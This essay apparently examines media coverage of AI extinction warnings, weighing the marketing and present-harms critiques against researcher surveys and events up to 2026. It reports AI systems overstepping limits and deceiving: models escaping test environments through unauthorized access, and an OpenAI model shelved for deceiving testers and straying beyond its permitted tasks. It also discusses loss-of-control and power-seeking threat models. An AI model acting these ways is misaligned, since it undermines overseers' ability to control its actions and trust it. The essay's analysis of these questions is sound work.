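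Samuel found that weighing the arguments directly has limits too. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, with the opposing view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument, but although she found both sides compelling, she could hardly hold them in mind together. She likened this to the drawing that looks like a duck and then a rabbit. She thinks it happens because each side brings a whole worldview, with its own assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence. If she is right, a reader who follows Asterisk's advice may still end up choosing whom to believe.

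### Doom as advertising

On the day the extinction statement came out, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared its signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Both comments appear in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. But Rushkoff also told the magazine that most of the signatories "mean well".

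The charge of marketing returned in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27 and had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger supported him and also said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon denied that the resignation was a "marketing stunt".

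The technology writer Brian Merchant disagrees with the warning but does not accuse Coxon of lying. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) describes what he calls "doom marketing", in which companies present their product as a threat to humanity so that investors, customers and governments will believe in its power. He also reports that engineers have worried about extinction since before the AI boom, and that many put the chance at 10 to 25%. But he denies that the machines are the problem. He writes that AI systems have hacked companies and produced kill lists because people programmed and directed them to.

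That is a fair description of the kill lists. It fits the escapes from the test environments less well, because the companies themselves say the models' access was unauthorized. Merchant would say that the companies are still responsible, and Bengio could agree. In Bengio's scenarios, people also build the system and give it orders, but the harm comes from something it does that they did not ask for.

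Philip Ball, a British science writer, makes a subtler version of this objection. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about thinking machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the industry now seems to believe the myth itself. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's claims came from and assumed that whoever makes a technology knows best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with "Wow. Oh my god."

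Ball is right about the interview, because an estimate like that calls for a follow-up question, such as how Hinton arrived at it. But since Ball accepts that the speakers are sincere, he is explaining why people believe in the danger, and that belief could be true even if its history is disreputable.

The cruder charge, that the warnings are a sales pitch, fits only people who gain when AI looks powerful, such as the head of an AI company. Hinton had left Google but still had some stake in the industry. O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that he had invested in Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, complained in the same article that such fears were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do, and that talk of extinction harmed practical policy work. He apparently did not want such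 warnings as publicity for Cohere.

The charge fits Bengio even less. He was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant, and he was asking for a pause that would have cost the industry money. The warnings have also brought the companies some unwelcome attention. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted fears voiced by the people building AI and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

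Pride is a more plausible motive than money. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders point out that Hinton and Bengio spent years fighting critics who doubted that a computer could ever mimic the mind. In *AI Risks* (2023), Schneier and Sanders suspect that the two men are now deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. Perhaps they are, but LeCun fought the same critics and thinks today's systems lack essential parts. When Hinton changed his mind, he also had to concede that the brain-like chips he worked on in his last years at Google were probably the inferior kind of computer, and pride doesn't obviously explain that.

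The reporter Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks the press is still scarred by cryptocurrency, and that its suspicion has become a bias of its own. She suggests asking people with different interests, such as academics, officials, both political parties and independent experts, and taking a claim seriously when many of them agree. She cites the risks of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons as examples that meet this test. Extinction through loss of control would meet it less well, since experts are divided. But LeCun and Ng object to that claim because they find it implausible, not because they think it is advertising.

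### Present harms

Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, had a different complaint about Hinton. Google had pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020, after Gebru studied the harms of large language models, and then forced out Mitchell too. Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. She called it a privilege to skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, which hurt people now, and "worry about something farther off".

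Her complaint affects how much credit Hinton deserves for speaking against his own interest, but not whether his argument about control is sound. He spoke at 75, as he was leaving Google, when he had less to lose than he would have had in 2020.

The broader objection is that regulators and the public have limited attention, and warnings about extinction use it up. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and an economic system unprepared for AI as problems that might get less attention as a result. Ng argued that working to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, leaves legislators less time for privacy, transparency or antitrust laws that technology companies would find less convenient.

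Bengio told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, and he had for years raised concerns about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs. In the spring of 2023 he still worried more about propagandists and hackers than about rogue machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Schneier and Sanders, who mostly side with the present-harms critics, also think civilization can tackle more than one problem at a time.

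Even if present and long-term dangers both matter, the critics object that attention to the long-term ones takes money and legislative time away from the present ones. Merchant, who is one of the critics, expects the opposite. He thinks fear of extinction is misplaced but may strengthen the movement against what the technology companies are already doing. The *Noema* essay suggests that some of the work overlaps, because reducing present dangers can also reduce long-term ones.

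Future Perfect wrote about the dispute in August 2022, before Hinton resigned. Piper's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* described one camp that works on privacy and bias, such as a program that gives a woman a lower credit limit than an otherwise identical man, and another that works on keeping control of more powerful systems. Samuel tried to bring the two camps together by treating the Amazon hiring program as a small case of misalignment. Vox returned to the two camps in a 2025 podcast series, *Good Robot*.

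### Who picks the experts

One suspicion is that a section inspired by effective altruism might simply quote the experts who agree with effective altruists. The section's origins give this some support. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the section's first year, Piper recalled first hearing rumors of the project at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018, where the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews was telling people about the Rockefeller Foundation grant.

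In August 2022 Future Perfect accepted $200,000 for a 2023 reporting project from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of the movement's best-known advocates. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* gives the project's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress", which does not seem to call for stories about extinction. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that autumn, amid revelations that it had used billions of dollars of its customers' money, and Vox put the project on hold. By then it had spent $14,000, and a spokesperson said that Future Perfect intended to give the rest to a restitution fund if one was set up.

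Matthews disclosed the grant in an article about the collapse. He wrote that Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence under the terms of this and all its other grants. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* calls his article an arrogant defense of effective altruism but dismisses the idea that Bankman-Fried bought the loyalty of the newsrooms he paid. It objects instead that journalists come to depend on rich patrons, whose money helps decide which subjects get covered.

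Vox's *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026) promises disclosure when Vox journalists write about a company that currently funds or invests in Vox, and states that funding does not dictate Vox's reporting. These rules guard against donors who want favorable stories, but they can do little about a writer who sincerely finds one group of experts more convincing and calls them first. In a section founded on a particular philosophy, that bias is more likely than donor influence.

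Vox has also published people who think the fear is overblown. Its podcast *The Gray Area* gave an episode to Tyler Austin Harper, who, according to Vox's notes, compared the present alarm with earlier extinction panics. In 2023 Vox ran *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, an essay by Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda that criticized stories from several outlets, including Vox. The outlets had reported that in an Air Force simulation a drone tried to kill its own operator, who stood in the way of its mission. The essay points out that no such simulation had taken place and that the official who told the story later called it a thought experiment. Newsrooms with no connection to effective altruism also believed the story, so its appeal was probably enough to explain the mistake.

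Samuel's essay on rival worldviews is stronger evidence against the suspicion of selective quotation, because she writes for Future Perfect and had argued for slowing AI down. Piper, too, had quoted LeCun and Etzioni in 2018. The suspicion is most plausible for the years when Future Perfect's readers heard mainly from Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, and much less so for Hinton and Bengio, whose warnings reached the public through the New York Times and the Associated Press and would have done so without Future Perfect.

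## What the evidence shows about the warnings

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, so readers can check whether the experts Future Perfect chose hold unusual views for their field. The surveys seem to contradict each other, mostly because their questions differed.

### How many researchers share the worry

In the newest survey, reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A survey three years earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 35%, and a faster one by 38%. The two questions are too different to show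 exactly how much opinion has moved. Researchers who want to slow down also don't necessarily expect extinction, since they may be worried about jobs or cyberattacks.

Most AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analyzed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by hand into about 50 categories. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

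The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the worries. They put alignment and control in a separate category (4%) and "eventual disempowerment of humans" in another (1%). Together with existential risk, these total at most about 8%, close to the figure for misinformation. A person's biggest worry is also a poor guide to the probabilities they would give. Someone can believe there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI ends humanity and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

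Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities. In the fall of 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, or 15% of those they reached. Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.

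| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

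The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance. (The question is still in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting it to 241 language models and comparing their answers with the researchers'. The models learned from human writing, so theirs is hardly an independent opinion.)

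The medians are inconsistent, though. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the participants who were asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, probably because the wording gave them a definite story to imagine. Forecasts of dates were even less reliable. Participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the dates surprising and suspect that the wording affected the answers, but they describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers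 asked.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many skeptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. Another concern is that Grace, who leads AI Impacts, was one of Samuel's sources in favor of slowing down.

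AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly good reply. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace also looked separately at participants who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5% too, so activists can't have produced that figure. But these participants had hardly thought about the subject, so their 5% isn't an informed estimate.

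Grace's sample is still probably better than O'Donovan's. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The replies they analyzed came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers unfamiliarity with AI safety as one explanation for the disagreement. In that survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. They might worry more if they read more, but it is just as possible that they found catastrophic risk implausible and saw no reason to read about it.

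Piper explained Grace's survey to readers of Future Perfect's newsletter in January 2024. She argued that the result was no fluke, since surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found much the same, and that by 2023 few researchers could have been new to the question. She was a little too confident about the second point, given how many had barely thought about it. But she also wrote that machine-learning researchers were "radically unsure" whether advanced AI would be wonderful or catastrophic, and that even the most respected of them disagreed. This was a fair reading of the survey, and much more careful than her 2018 claim about what most AI experts believed.

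People who study AI risk professionally also disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to each choose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%.

### Why people signed the pause letter

A signature is harder to interpret than a survey answer because the signer doesn't choose the words. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the first people to sign the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote the resulting paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 signers, mainly the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early ones with a connection to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

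Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong, but expected the famous names on the list to attract attention. One anonymous signer hadn't read all of the letter.

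Only a few signers shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Many more talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and people becoming attached to chatbots. Vardi wouldn't say whether doomsday was coming, but he said existing dangers needed to be dealt with first. But the signers agreed that companies were moving too fast with systems nobody understood, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

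Some of these everyday worries have the same root as the fear of extinction. Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), described the problem of a system that optimizes what people asked for instead of what they wanted. This is misalignment, whether or not it leads to extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be cases where "you only have one shot". LeCun's reassurance holds only if there are no such cases.

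Everyone interviewed had signed, so the interviews can't represent the field, and MIT is overrepresented. Those who agreed to a half-hour interview may also have had more to say, or more reservations to explain, than those who didn't reply.

The pause letter's thousands of signatures are hard to read as thousands of predictions of extinction. When Bengio explained his signature in April 2023, for example, he mostly feared propagandists and a race between companies. The extinction statement, by contrast, is a single sentence about extinction, so someone who thought the risk negligible would have had little reason to sign it.

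More recent statements call for the same caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned of "a real risk" that, as companies automate AI research, AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. But they didn't mention extinction, and they asked the American government only to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish that coordination might be needed. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI is going to transform the world as much as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it.

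The request bears on Hinton's objection that nobody can tell who is developing AI in secret. Three years after he raised it, more than a thousand people inside the companies asked for work on the technical and political means of pacing development, which would have to solve that problem.

### What has happened since 2023

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio said that very capable AI would arrive much sooner than they had thought, and that people might lose control of it. The first claim has held up well.

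METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, but the comparison is rough because the newer tasks are harder.

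Most researchers did not expect such fast progress. In 2023, Grace's survey participants thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

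Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI doesn't begin until 2028, so nobody can judge it yet, but it already looks much better than his earlier guess of decades to centuries. He had suspected that a modest new idea might close the remaining gap to human-level AI, and training in step-by-step reasoning has since greatly improved language models. Hinton's remark in May 2023 that the systems were "very close" to human intelligence is too vague to judge right or wrong, but he was sensible to give up his forecast of 30 to 50 years.

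The record on control is more mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters also cited the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

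Hinton could fairly point to this as evidence that better models don't automatically become more obedient, and that one of the richest laboratories in the world still can't reliably make them so. LeCun could reply that the engineers found a fault in testing and held the product back, as he said they would. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Hinton and LeCun are both right about this case, but they disagree about what happens when a system is good enough at deception to pass the tests. This case can't settle that disagreement, because the model failed the tests.

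Deceiving testers and exceeding instructions also fall short of seeking power. Grace and colleagues had asked participants how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and events so far have mostly confirmed that expectation. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 come closer to power-seeking, because Omohundro's argument predicts that a system with a goal will try to get more computing resources. But the companies noticed the escapes and added monitoring, whereas the extinction argument requires a system that people can't stop.

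Nor does fast progress tell anyone how likely that is. In Bengio's formula from June 2023, it mainly raises *A*, the chance that people will soon know how to build superhuman AI cheaply. With the invented numbers used earlier, raising *A* from 50% to 95% takes the risk from about 5% to about 9%. For someone who puts *D*, the chance that existing defenses hold, at 99% instead of 90%, the same progress takes it from about 0.5% to about 0.9%. These two people could agree completely about the pace of AI and still differ tenfold about the danger. (Faster progress may lower *D* as well, by leaving less time to prepare. How much is another judgment about defenses, not about neural networks.)

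The progress that alarmed Hinton and Bengio seems to have led AI researchers, on average, to expect advanced AI sooner but not to consider it more dangerous. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio all came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Over that period, researchers moved their date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of extinction stayed the same, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

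The absence of a catastrophe by December 2026 isn't evidence against the two men either, since neither had predicted one by then.

Both are still worried, and so are some people with inside knowledge. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

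Hinton, by then a Nobel laureate, said that month that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". Nearly half of Grace's participants had given a number at least that high in 2023, but their estimates covered a century or had no deadline, while he was responding to an estimate for the next ten years. That makes his view considerably more alarming than theirs. He has also become more definite about remedies. In 2023 he said it was not at all clear what anyone should do, but he now wants companies to get approval before they release powerful models.

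Bengio has been optimistic about Scientist AI since January 2026, which is compatible with his continued alarm. He thinks he may know how to build a safe machine, but the companies with the most computing power are building a different kind.
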